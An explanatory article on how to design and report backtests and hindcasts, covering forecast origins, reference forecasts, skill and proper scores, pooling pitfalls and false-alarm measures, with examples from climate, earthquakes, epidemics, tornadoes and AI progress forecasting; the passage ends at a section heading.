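# How to evaluate and report backtests and hindcasts, including those of AI progress forecasts

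## What are backtests and hindcasts?

A backtest, or hindcast, tests a predictive method on the past. The tester picks a past date, gives the method only what people could have known on that date, and compares its prediction with what then happened. Climate scientists call this a hindcast, while people in finance and AI call it a backtest. The United Nations' climate panel, IPCC (2018), defines a hindcast as a forecast for a past period "using only information available before the beginning of the forecast". In *Backtesting with LLMs*, FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, gives a finance example based on the rule that a share is cheap when the whole company costs less than ten times last year's earnings. To backtest the rule, an analyst uses old market records to list every company that met it at each date, then works out what a buyer would have earned.

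Under the IPCC's definition, forecasters can use a series of hindcasts to calibrate a system, which means correcting the errors it tends to make. They can also use the series to estimate the system's average skill, meaning its improvement over some simple rule, as a guide to how it may perform in future. Researchers now run the same kind of test on predictions of AI progress and of how an AI model will behave after public release.

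ICPAC's *Glossary*, from an East African climate centre, defines "hindcast" more loosely than the IPCC does. It counts any model run over a historical period, as long as no observations are fed in during the run to correct the model. A run can meet that definition and still use information from after its start date, which the IPCC's definition forbids.

### The five parts of a test

Every backtest has a forecast origin, a set of allowed information, a target, a score and a reference forecast. If a write-up omits any of these, readers cannot tell what the result means.

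The forecast origin is the date from which a prediction runs, and the forecast may not use any information from after that date. The lead time is the interval between the origin and the outcome. Accuracy can both fall and rise as lead time grows, and a single overall figure would hide these changes. In *Common Issues in Verification of Climate Forecasts and Projections*, Risbey, Squire and colleagues (2022) built a toy model of global temperature and measured its skill relative to a forecast of the historical average. Skill was high at first, then fell over the next few years as the model became less able to predict natural ups and downs. It later rose again because steady warming, which the model predicted correctly, moved temperatures away from the historical average.

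It can be hard to decide what information a backtest should be allowed to use, as climate projections show. Risbey and colleagues describe how modellers running a projection over past decades usually supply the greenhouse gas and aerosol levels that actually occurred. Such a run tests whether the model responds correctly to known levels, but not whether anyone could have predicted those levels. The same choice arises for a method that predicts AI performance from computing power. The tester can supply the computing power that developers went on to use, or only what an observer at the forecast origin would have guessed. Both tests are legitimate, but only the second measures foresight about AI performance as a whole.

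A study of AI models at OpenAI, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, illustrates the other three parts. It predicted how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave in ChatGPT. The target was the share of replies showing each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour between the 7th and the 21st day after release. The score was a penalty that grows as the observed count becomes less probable under the predicted rate. The main reference forecast was that each rate would stay where it had been for the previous model. Such a reference forecast is deliberately simple, and a method that cannot beat it adds no predictive value.

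### A worked example

Suppose AI developers compete on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, and the best score at the end of each year from 2018 to 2025 was 10, 18, 30, 37, 50, 55, 70 and 74 per cent (invented numbers). A researcher wants to know whether a simple trend rule can predict next year's best score. The rule adds the average yearly gain so far to the latest score. The researcher measures the size of each forecast's error in percentage points and compares it with the error of a reference forecast that the score will not change.

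The earliest origin is the end of 2020, when the researcher may use only the scores 10, 18 and 30. These rose by an average of 10 points a year, so the rule gives a forecast of 30 + 10 = 40 for 2021. The actual score was 37, so the error is 3 points, compared with 7 for a "no change" forecast of 30. The researcher then moves the origin to the end of 2021, adds the 37 to the record, recomputes the average gain and predicts the next score. These steps repeat until no scores are left to predict.

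| Forecast origin | Average yearly gain so far | Forecast for next year | Outcome | Error of trend rule | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 10 | 40 | 37 | 3 | 7 |
| End of 2021 | 9 | 46 | 50 | 4 | 13 |
| End of 2022 | 10 | 60 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| End of 2023 | 9 | 64 | 70 | 6 | 15 |
| End of 2024 | 10 | 80 | 74 | 6 | 4 |
| Mean | | | | 4.8 | 8.8 |

The trend rule's mean error is 4.8 points, compared with 8.8 for the "no change" reference. Its skill is 1 − 4.8/8.8, or about 0.45, which means its mean error is about 45 per cent lower than the reference's.

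Forecasters call this procedure rolling-origin evaluation or time series cross-validation (R Documentation, *Time series cross-validation*). The alternative is a fixed origin, with one split between the data for building the method and the data for testing it. A single split can mislead. In the table, testing only from the end of 2024 would make the trend rule look worse than assuming no change, while testing only from the end of 2023 would make it look more than twice as good. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, explains that one outlier or sudden jump in the series can let a poor model win a single test. Tashman (2000), who reviewed how forecasters carry out such tests, found that rolling origins, several test periods and refitting the method at each origin all make the results for a single series more reliable.

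The researcher must still choose how much of the record to use and whether to refit the rule at each origin. In the example above, the record grew with each origin. The researcher could instead keep its length constant by dropping the oldest score whenever a new one is added. If the record holds only the two latest scores, the trend rule repeats last year's gain, and its mean error rises to 8.0 points, hardly better than forecasting no change. The researcher could also never refit, and add the 10 points a year estimated at the end of 2020 to every later score. This version has the lowest mean error of all, 4.4 points, but Tashman advises refitting, and five forecasts are too few to overturn that advice.

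Longer lead times leave even fewer cases. The same eight scores yield five forecasts one year ahead, four forecasts two years ahead and three forecasts three years ahead. In Svetunkov's example, which uses a longer series of 25 observations, eight origins give eight, seven and six forecasts at the corresponding leads. A tester with extra data can start and stop the origins earlier so that every lead time has the same number of cases, but a benchmark that is only a few years old doesn't provide that extra data.

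### Four grades of evidence

How much a good score is worth depends on what the researchers knew when they settled on the method.

The weakest evidence is a fit to data already used, such as a curve drawn through all eight benchmark scores and judged by how closely it passes them. A close fit shows that the formula can describe the record, but very little else, since a formula with enough adjustable parts can follow almost any record. For example, in *Pseudo-prospective testing of 5-year earthquake forecasts for California using inlabru*, Bayliss, Naylor and colleagues (2022) describe earlier work on their own models as essentially a retrospective test, which compared the models with the observed earthquake locations to learn which ingredients were useful.

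A backtest is better if it scores a model on a past period that was not used to fit it. Bayliss and colleagues (2022) fitted models to Californian earthquakes from 1985 to 2005 and scored them on three later five-year periods, so the models could not do well merely by fitting the earthquakes they were scored on. Models built on the full earthquake record did well in 2006–2011, models built on a record without aftershocks and similar clusters did better in 2011–2016, and both kinds did less well in 2016–2021. But all three periods were in the past when the paper came out, and anyone designing a model could know where the large earthquakes had struck. Seismologists call such a test pseudo-prospective. Bayliss and colleagues regard it as a necessary but not sufficient step towards a real test of forecasting power, which seems right.

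In an outcome-blinded test, forecasters fix their predictions after the outcome exists but before they look at it. Williams and colleagues ran such a test with GPT-5.4 Thinking. They registered a set of predictions on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and later made their simulation more realistic and registered revised predictions on 20 April. They report that nobody on the study team looked at the outcome data until 21 April. If so, they cannot have adjusted the predictions to fit the data, but outsiders have to take their report on trust. Blinding also does not rule out indirect knowledge. The model had been in public use for weeks by 20 April, so a researcher could have learned about its behaviour from colleagues or users without opening the data.

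In a prospective test, forecasters record their predictions before the outcome occurs, so knowledge of the outcome can't influence them. The predictions of 6 March were prospective. The most developed example is the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, which runs prospective tests with statistical methods and data sets fixed in advance. The *Preface to the Focus Section* (2018) on its work reports that four centres were evaluating more than 400 models and model versions. A prospective prediction can still come true by luck, and a group can still report selectively if it is able to register many forecasts and publish only the one that came true.

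Unusually, the OpenAI study reports three stages of one comparison side by side, which shows how much the grade matters. Williams and colleagues compared their method with the previous model's rates and with estimates from a set of deliberately difficult prompts, for nine kinds of misbehaviour. The relevant measure is the p-value, the probability of an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the method were no better.

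| Stage | What the team knew | Kinds predicted better | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March predictions | Model not yet released | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April predictions | Model released, outcomes not inspected | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final analysis | Outcomes inspected, errors corrected | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected a mistake in the estimates from the difficult prompts, which made their method look worse. Correcting it was honest, and they also say that the last result is not confirmatory, even though it falls below the customary threshold of 0.05. The change from 0.13 to 0.006 is harder to interpret. The more realistic simulation may well have been a real improvement, but nine categories are too few to distinguish that from chance. The method did not show a statistically significant advantage at any of the three stages over assuming that the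 previous model's rates would continue.

### Why researchers backtest

Prospective tests are much stronger, but they often take too long to be the only tests. The earthquake collaboratory began testing one-day forecasts for California in 2007, and it took a decade of testing to produce the first results that *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of 1-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California* presents, for 24 models and nearly 600 earthquakes. Climate projections look many decades ahead, and Risbey and colleagues note that hindcasts are one of the few ways to check them. Their toy experiment also shows that a stable estimate of skill can take more cases than a live test could collect. They launched a forecast in each of 150 simulated years, and the skill scores still varied noticeably from one lead time to the next.

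AI forecasters also have the problem of short archives. Williams and colleagues used four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and for three of them could only work retrospectively. At its average pace, the top score on the invented benchmark above would reach the 100 per cent ceiling in about three years, so a researcher who insisted on prospective evidence for the trend rule would collect only about three annual forecasts before the benchmark stopped being useful. FutureSearch has a live record as well as its backtests. In August 2025 its systems issued forecasts for every company in the S&P 500 share index, and by May 2026, according to the company, a paper portfolio based on them had gained 26.6 per cent, against 16.9 per cent for the index. But nine months of share prices are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts of company revenue will be five or more years ahead.

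Researchers also use backtests to develop forecasting methods. They can change a model, score the new version on twenty past years the same day, and drop it if it does worse. With live forecasts, each comparison would take as long as the lead time.

Some forecasters cannot be backtested. FutureSearch points out that nobody backtests human traders, because a person cannot forget what happened and say what they would have predicted in 2016, before the Brexit vote. The same is true of an expert's judgement about the future of AI, so only forecasts that the expert recorded at the time can count. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can be backtested to a limited extent. Their training data stops at some date, so testers can try them on later events, but FutureSearch estimates that this leaves only a few months for an up-to-date model.

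A method that predicted the past well may also fail to predict the future. Investors who notice a profitable pattern trade on it until the profit disappears. Greenhouse gases push the climate into a state that did not occur during the hindcast period. Risbey and colleagues call it an open question how far skill over past decades applies to the distant future.

The problem peculiar to backtesting, however, comes from the tester. FutureSearch's point about traders also applies to whoever designs the test. A researcher can easily withhold the scores after 2020 from a trend rule, but cannot forget having lived through those years. Without intending to cheat, the researcher may pick this benchmark because its scores rose so steadily, or start the record in 2018 because earlier years look odd. In the example, the version that adds a constant 10 points a year had the smallest error. None of its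 forecasts used scores from after the origin, but a researcher who published only that version would still be relying on later knowledge, because nobody at the end of 2020 could have known to choose it. Later knowledge can also leak in through the data themselves.

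## What must a forecast beat to count as skilful?

The trend rule in the worked example had a skill of about 0.45, but only relative to a forecast of no change. The general formula is

skill = 1 − (score of the method ÷ score of the reference forecast)

for any score on which lower is better and a perfect forecast gets zero. A perfect method has a skill of 1, a method that does exactly as well as the reference has a skill of 0, and a method that does worse has negative skill. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, separates skill from accuracy, which is simply how close forecasts come to the truth. Someone who forecasts no rain in a desert will be accurate on most days, but has no skill, because anyone could do the same.

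Whether a method counts as skilful can depend on the reference it is compared with. The table below compares the trend rule's five forecasts with three references, each using only the benchmark scores available at the forecast origin.

| Reference forecast | Its forecast for 2021 (outcome 37) | Its mean error | Skill of the trend rule (from unrounded errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all scores so far | 19.3 | 28.4 | 0.83 |
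| No change | 30 | 8.8 | 0.45 |
| Straight line fitted to all scores so far | 39.3 | 3.3 | −0.44 |

A researcher who reported only the top row could claim to have removed 83 per cent of the error, but the straight line, which is easy to fit in a spreadsheet, did better than the rule. Five forecasts are too few to show that the line is better in general, but they are enough to show that a skill of 0.83 means little unless readers know what the method was compared with.

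### Scoring probabilities

Many forecasts give the probability of an event, and the usual way to score them is the Brier score. For each forecast, the tester counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares the difference between that and the stated probability. The Brier score is the average of these squares. A forecast of 70 per cent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

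The Brier score is proper, which means that forecasters cannot expect to do better by stating a probability they don't believe. If an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but states p, their expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by stating their true belief. Scores with this property are called proper. Averaging the absolute differences between forecasts and outcomes, instead of the squared differences, gives an improper score. A forecaster who believes 70 per cent then expects a score of 0.42 for saying 70 per cent but 0.30 for saying 100 per cent, so exaggerating improves the expected score. Smith, Suckling and colleagues (2015), in *Towards improving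 the framework for probabilistic forecast evaluation*, prefer proper scores even when no human forecaster is involved. A researcher who tunes a model to minimise an improper score can end up with an overconfident model.

Two proper scores can still rank imperfect forecasts differently. Smith and colleagues favour the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose an event occurs after one forecaster gave it a probability of 1 per cent and another gave it 0.01 per cent. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores (in base 2) are 6.6 and 13.3. A forecaster who called the event impossible would get an infinitely bad logarithmic score. Some statisticians consider that too harsh, though one member of Smith's team, who works in insurance, wants that penalty. The logarithmic score seems the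 better choice when the main worry is a rare disaster, as long as forecasters know about the penalty in advance.

Fricker, Ferro and Stephenson (2013), in *Three recommendations for evaluating climate predictions*, point out that a forecaster who gives a single number minimises the expected absolute error by stating the median of their probability distribution, and the expected squared error by stating the mean. The two can be far apart for a quantity that might turn out to be very large, so forecasters should say which one they are giving.

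A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time, and the same holds for every other probability they state. Calibration alone is not enough. Someone who gives the base rate every time is calibrated, but never distinguishes a likely case from an unlikely one. Statisticians call the ability to make such distinctions resolution. They split the Brier score into three parts:

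Brier score = base-rate score + penalty for miscalibration − credit for resolution.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simple way to find these parts. The tester replaces each stated probability with how often the event happened when that probability was given. The penalty for miscalibration is the amount by which this correction improves the score, and the credit for resolution is the amount by which the corrected forecasts beat the base rate. Forecasts are therefore skilful relative to the base rate only if their resolution is greater than their miscalibration.

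### Choosing the reference

A good reference is the best simple forecast anyone could have made at the forecast origin. Which simple forecast is best depends on how the quantity behaves.

The base rate suits events whose frequency fluctuates around a stable level, at lead times so long that the present state barely helps predict the outcome. A forecast of no change suits quantities that move slowly compared with the lead time. For a series with a stable average, which one is better depends on r, the correlation between each value and the next. If the variance of the series is σ², a forecast of the average has an expected squared error of σ², and a forecast of no change has one of 2σ²(1 − r), so no change is better only when r is above 0.5.

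A mixture of the base rate and no change is at least as good as either. If the forecast is the average plus r times the latest departure from it, the expected squared error is σ²(1 − r²). When r is 0.5, this is 25 per cent lower than the error of either simple forecast. A complicated model could therefore show a skill of 0.25 against both while only halving the latest departure. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (Murphy, 1992) considers such mixtures as a reference for weather forecasts.

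A continued trend is the natural reference when the quantity has been growing or shrinking steadily. A simple regression (a formula fitted to past data) is appropriate when a few known quantities already predict much of the outcome. El Niño forecasters, for instance, use a regression on recent values, recent trends and historical averages as a "no skill" control (Lloyd-Hughes, 2004).

Epidemiologists mostly use a forecast of no change as the baseline. To turn it into a probability forecast, they centre it on the latest weekly count and take its spread from past week-to-week changes, with rises and falls equally likely. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) included such a baseline among the 28 models of weekly US deaths it compared. The baseline is harder to beat than it sounds, and only six of 23 influenza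 models did so in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021-22 and 2022-23 seasons* (Mathis, 2023). For West Nile virus, *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics* also treats case counts from past years as a competitive benchmark.

How many models pass such a test depends heavily on the baseline. *Mind the Baseline* compares ten baselines on COVID-19 and influenza forecasts. The share of influenza models that beat the baseline ranged from 10 to 93 per cent, and the ranking of the models also changed. None of the ten baselines met all the researchers' criteria for a good one. A claim that a model "beat the baseline" is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the researchers chose the baseline before seeing the results or report several. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, the team specified only a no-change reference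 in advance. They later added a continued trend and a smoothed average of past values because they wanted comparisons that were simple but not completely naive. Adding references openly does no harm, but replacing a hard reference with an easy one after seeing the results would make the models look more skilful than they are.

Sometimes a better forecast than any of these is already public. ForecastBench, a contest for AI forecasting systems, includes questions from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. According to the forum post *The copier line*, the contest's tournament ranking uses the market price on the day a forecast is due as the reference, because the competing systems have tools that others lack. A system that only copied that price would therefore show no skill.

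Seasonal climate forecasts show how an outdated reference can create apparent skill. From 1997, the International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI) forecast whether each season would be cool, normal or warm, using categories that each covered a third of the seasons in an earlier 30-year period. The climate had warmed since then, and Barnston, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI’s Seasonal Climate Forecasts*, found that 68 per cent of seasons in the tropics were warm. The forecasts of warm seasons had a Brier score of 0.273, compared with 0.341 for a reference that always gave warm a probability of one third, so their skill was 0.20.

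Someone who always said 68 per cent would have scored about 0.218, and relative to that reference the IRI forecasts have a skill of −0.25. The comparison is too harsh, because nobody knew beforehand that 68 per cent of seasons would be warm. The average of the latest ten years was available and would have been a fairer reference, as well as a better one than the old one-third rate. Barnston and colleagues suggest that the forecasts might have kept up with the warming better if the institute had let that average influence them. The forecasts did contain some information. Given one warm season and one that was not warm, they assigned the warm one a higher probability about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Their main fault was calibration, since on average they gave warm seasons a probability of only 43 per cent.

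### Pooling unlike cases

Even a sensible reference becomes easy to beat if the tester applies one base rate to cases whose rates differ. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where no forecast can improve on each island's long-run averages. If 10 per cent of days are hot on one island and 90 per cent on the other, a forecaster who states each island's rate every day gets a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09 on either island.

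If the tester pools equal numbers of days from both islands, the overall base rate is 50 per cent, and a constant reference forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. The forecaster's skill is then 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64, although they know nothing about any particular day. Their skill is zero when measured against each island's own base rate. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days on each island and found that the reported skill kept rising as they moved the islands' average temperatures further apart.

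The same error makes good and mediocre forecasters harder to tell apart. A second forecaster with real foresight might halve the Brier score on both islands, to 0.045. Their true skill would be 0.5, compared with zero for the first forecaster. The pooled calculation would give the second forecaster 0.82 and the first 0.64, shrinking the gap from 0.5 to 0.18.

Hamill and Juras also found the problem in 25 winters of real rain forecasts for the United States, which they evaluated with a score based on hits and false alarms. The score was about 0.42 when they pooled the whole country. It fell to about 0.28 when they grouped places with similar rainfall frequencies, scored each group separately and averaged the results. Pooling had also given too much weight to rainy places, where the forecasts were better.

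They recommend scoring each group separately, as they did with the rain forecasts, or redefining the event so that its base rate is the same everywhere. For the two islands, the event could be a day warmer than that island's median. Scores for small groups are unreliable, though, and people who need to know whether it will be hot may not care about the local median. Their simplest advice is to run base-rate forecasts through the whole scoring procedure first and check that those forecasts get a skill of zero.

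Comparing AI forecasts with a pooled base rate could easily mislead. If half the questions are about whether a new model will solve problems that almost every model solves, and half are about problems that almost none do, a forecaster who knows only which problems are hard will look impressive. Williams and colleagues avoided this in their OpenAI study by using a separate reference for each kind of misbehaviour.

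### Quantities that mostly rise

A trend can create the same error over time, because early and late years differ much as the two islands do. A trend also makes correlation, which measures how closely forecasts and outcomes move together, almost useless as evidence of foresight.

On the invented benchmark, someone who predicted scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per cent for the years 2021 to 2025 would have been wrong by an average of 54 points. But their predictions would have had a correlation of 0.98 with the outcomes, because both series rose. The correlation is 0.95 for "no change" and 0.94 for the trend rule, even though the trend rule's mean error is little more than half that of "no change". If the researcher instead correlates the yearly gains that the trend rule predicted with the actual gains, the correlation is −0.96. The rule got the average pace roughly right, which is useful, but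 it didn't help to tell fast years from slow ones.

Fricker and colleagues found a similar effect in hindcasts of global temperature from a German climate model. For predictions of the second year after each forecast origin, the correlation with observations was 0.43 in 1962–1981 and 0.75 in 1982–2002. Over the whole period it was 0.76, higher than in either half. Even a poor hindcast resembles the temperatures at its starting date, so a long warming trend is enough to make hindcasts and outcomes rise together. Combining the halves also made the model look better calibrated than it was. It predicted above-average temperatures too often in the first half and too rarely in the second. These errors partly cancelled out, and the penalty for miscalibration fell from over 0.04 in each half to 0.009 over the whole period.

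The first recommendation for decadal climate hindcasts is to use measures that average a separate score for each forecast, such as the mean squared error or the Brier score. The result for a whole period is then a weighted average of the results for its parts, so it can never be better than the best part. Anyone who reports a correlation should warn readers that the trend may have inflated it. The second recommendation is to use fair measures, which would have given forecasters no reason to change their predictions if they had known how they would be scored. For probability forecasts, this means using proper scores.

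Their third recommendation is to test predictions over a range of averaging periods. In their example, the climate model was hardly better than the historical average when predicting single months, but had positive skill when predicting averages of three months or more. Smith and colleagues are more sceptical about longer averages. With a different climate model, they found that forecasts of five-year averages had about as much skill as forecasts of single years.

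Averaging scores does not by itself correct for a weak reference. Fricker and colleagues caution that their skill scores may contain spurious skill because the reference was the average temperature over the whole hindcast period. When the climate is warming, that average is too warm for the early years and too cool for the late ones.

Smith and colleagues used a harder reference for global temperature. It starts from the latest observed temperature and adds the changes seen over intervals of the same length elsewhere in the record. This rule contains no physics, yet it clearly beat a fixed distribution of past temperatures. One climate model gave the actual outcome about 70 per cent more probability than the rule did one year ahead, and about 40 per cent more at longer lead times. An earlier test of a different climate model found no advantage over the rule. With only the fixed distribution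 as a reference, the researchers could not have known whether a model's apparent skill came from its physics or just from starting at the current temperature.

The choice of baseline matters for any quantity that mostly rises, such as the best AI score so far on a fixed benchmark, which can never fall. An average of past scores will be too low whenever the record improves, and a forecast of "no change" can only be right or too low. A method that predicts growth will therefore tend to beat both, even without any insight into AI, so it also needs to be compared with a forecast that extends the past trend.

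That trend must also have a shape that suits the quantity being forecast. If a quantity has gone from 1 to 2 to 4 and next reaches 8, a forecast of no change gives 4 and a forecast that repeats the latest gain gives 6. Someone who assumes another doubling gets 8, and has a perfect skill of 1 against both. The reference for such a quantity should be a constant growth rate. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a straight line that was hard to beat in the middle of the range becomes too easy to beat near the top.

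## How should false alarms and misses be counted?

A forecast can also be a yes or no, such as a tornado warning or a prediction that one kind of AI misbehaviour will become more common after a release. These forecasts can have two kinds of error, misses and false alarms, and how well the method scores depends heavily on how the tester counts them.

Meteorologists learned this from John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps. In the spring of 1884 he forecast, for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, whether the next 8 or 16 hours would bring a tornado. His results, as Murphy (1996) sets them out in *The Finley Affair*, were:

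| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, an accuracy of 96.6 per cent. Two months after he published his results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2 per cent of the time. Nearly all of Finley's correct forecasts were correct negatives, which are easy to get because tornadoes are rare.

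Yet Finley did know something about tornadoes. If he had issued his 100 alarms at random, only about 1.8 would have coincided with a tornado. Ebert and Milne (2022) note in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* that 28 did, just over 15 times as many.

### Scores from the table

| Score | Calculation | Finley's result |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | hits ÷ all events | 28/51 = 0.55 |
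| False alarm ratio | false alarms ÷ all alarms | 72/100 = 0.72 |
| False alarm rate | false alarms ÷ all non-events | 72/2,752 = 0.026 |
| Peirce score | hit rate − false alarm rate | 0.52 |
| Heidke score | 1 − (share of forecasts wrong ÷ share wrong with random alarms) | 1 − 3.39%/5.26% = 0.36 |

The Peirce and Heidke scores both give zero to a forecaster who never raises an alarm and to one who always does. The logician C. S. Peirce derived his score in 1884 by imagining that an infallible forecaster had made some of the forecasts and a random one had made the rest. Finley's table matches a mix in which the infallible forecaster made 52 per cent of the forecasts. The Heidke score is the skill formula from the previous section, with the same number of alarms issued at random as the reference forecast.

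The table also gives an odds ratio of about 45, which compares the odds of a tornado after an alarm (28 to 72) with the odds after a forecast of no tornado (23 to 2,680). Even specialists can misread this ratio. CAWCR, in *Finley Tornados*, interprets it as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit and not a false alarm. Those odds were actually 28 to 72, so an alarm was more likely to be wrong than right.

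### Two measures with almost the same name

The false alarm ratio and the false alarm rate divide Finley's 72 false alarms by different totals. The ratio is the share of his alarms that were wrong, which was 72 per cent, while the rate is the share of cases without a tornado in which he raised an alarm, which was 2.6 per cent.

Researchers often confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on US weather warnings, gave a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for tornado warnings in 2003. That figure is the ratio, because it means that about three in four warnings were wrong. The paper's later correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), also surveyed other papers in the journals of the American Meteorological Society. Of 26 articles from 2001 to 2007 that used the terms, 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

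The correction suggests calling the rate "probability of false detection" and the ratio "probability of false alarm", but engineers who test threat detectors already use "probability of false alarm" for the rate. "Hit rate" is ambiguous too, since some avalanche researchers use it for accuracy. The correction's other suggestion, that authors should state how they calculated each figure, is more useful.

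### Why most alarms for rare events are wrong

A method can have a high hit rate and a low false alarm rate and still be wrong most times it raises an alarm. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of events and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of non-events. If 1 per cent of 10,000 cases are events, it will catch 90 of the 100 events. It will also raise 495 false alarms among the 9,900 non-events, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15 per cent, will be correct.

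In general, if h is the hit rate, f the false alarm rate and p the base rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = hp ÷ [hp + f(1 − p)].

| Base rate | Share of alarms that are correct (h = 90%, f = 5%) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

The method has the same Peirce score, 0.85, in every row. To make half of its alarms correct at a base rate of 1 per cent, its developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent without losing any hits.

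This matters when someone tests a method on a balanced set of past cases, half of them events, and then uses it where events are rare. The share of alarms that are correct will be lower there, even if the hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same. A tester should either keep the real base rate in the backtest or use the formula to recalculate that share.

Ebert and Milne think forecasters of rare disasters should expect many false alarms. They discuss a method that finds the past days most similar to today and predicts an avalanche if at least k of them had one. In Swiss data, at least 70 per cent of its avalanche predictions were wrong, whatever the value of k. They argue that the share of alarms that prove correct does not measure a forecaster's skill, partly because it ignores misses. That seems right, but anyone deciding whether to act on an alarm still needs to know that share.

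### Peirce or Heidke?

Ebert and Milne argue that the Peirce score is the only score in the literature suited to rare and severe events. They say a suitable score must correct for forecasts that are right by luck, which rules out accuracy. It should also take the events as given and judge the forecasts against them, because forecasters try to match the weather and cannot change it. Finally, it should penalise a miss more than a false alarm.

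They illustrate the last requirement with two sets of forecasts that are both 98.8 per cent accurate. The first has one miss and five false alarms, and the second has five misses and one false alarm. The Heidke score is 0.619 for both, but the Peirce score is 0.823 for the first and 0.498 for the second.

The choice of score can change which forecasts people receive. In the avalanche example, a higher k means fewer alarms. The Peirce score was highest at k = 2 for the Swiss data and k = 3 for the Scottish data, while the Heidke score was highest at k = 3 for the Swiss data and k = 5 for the Scottish data. A service that tuned its method with the Heidke score would therefore warn less often than one that used the Peirce score.

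The weakness of the Peirce score is that the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm depends only on the base rate. Finley lost 1/51 of a point for each miss and 1/2,752 for each false alarm, so one miss counted as much as 54 false alarms. If tornadoes had been ten times rarer, a miss would have counted as much as about 540, even though each tornado would have done the same damage. A forecaster who wants a high Peirce score should raise an alarm whenever the probability of an event exceeds the base rate, which was 1.8 per cent for Finley. Ebert and Milne, who prefer the Peirce score, accept that it encourages more alarms than the Heidke score and add that its weighting is a liability when severe events are common.

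All these scores also depend on what counts as one case. Murphy describes how a meteorologist named Curtis scored Finley's forecasts for June 1885 by dividing hits by the number of occasions with an alarm, a tornado or both. The score was 0.21 for the original districts and 0.40 when Curtis also took adjacent districts into account. Forecasts for larger areas are easier to get right but less informative.

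The number of correct negatives is especially easy to inflate. If Finley had added 10,000 forecasts of no tornado for places and seasons that never have any, his accuracy would have risen to 99.3 per cent and his false alarm rate would have fallen from 2.6 to 0.6 per cent, but his false alarm ratio would have stayed at 72 per cent. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, describes a way to address this when counting tornado warnings. It divides the map into grid points, classifies each point in each minute as a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct negative, and filters the correct negatives using radar data.

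### Alarms in time and space

Earthquake alarms raise the same difficulty, because an alarm can cover any length of time and any area, so there is no natural way to count the occasions when nothing happened. Seismologists often use a Molchan diagram instead, which plots the share of earthquakes missed against the share of total time or area under alarm. A straight line runs from no alarms, which miss every earthquake, to a permanent alarm everywhere, which misses none. Random alarms fall on this line on average, since alarms covering 30 per cent of the time should miss about 70 per cent of earthquakes. A good method lies well below the line.

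Finley's forecasts can go on the same diagram. His alarms covered 3.6 per cent of occasions and missed 45 per cent of tornadoes, whereas random alarms with the same coverage would have missed about 96 per cent. If a method gives a level of danger rather than a yes or no, the tester can draw a curve by lowering the alarm threshold step by step.

For rare events, this curve is almost an upside-down ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold changes. Weather forecasters often summarise an ROC curve by the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for random forecasts. Hamill and Juras found that pooling data from places with different base rates also inflates this area.

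The Molchan diagram has the same problem when its axis measures unweighted area. Suppose 80 per cent of a country's earthquakes strike in 10 per cent of its territory. A permanent alarm there covers 10 per cent of the country and misses only 20 per cent of earthquakes, so it appears far better than chance without predicting anything. Weighting each area by its long-run earthquake rate fixes this. The permanent alarm then covers 80 per cent of the weighted area and still misses 20 per cent of earthquakes, which puts it on the line for chance.

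A few successes can also be luck. If random alarms cover 30 per cent of the weighted time and area, they will catch at least three of four independent earthquakes about 8 per cent of the time.

Much of the dispute over VAN, a Greek method for predicting earthquakes from electrical signals in the ground, was about this kind of comparison with chance. Critics argued in the 1990s that its predictions allowed such wide margins of time, place and magnitude that its successes were no better than luck. Its supporters disagreed with them about which margins were fair and which earthquakes should count. A tester can avoid that argument only by setting those rules before scoring any predictions.

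### The forecaster's dilemma

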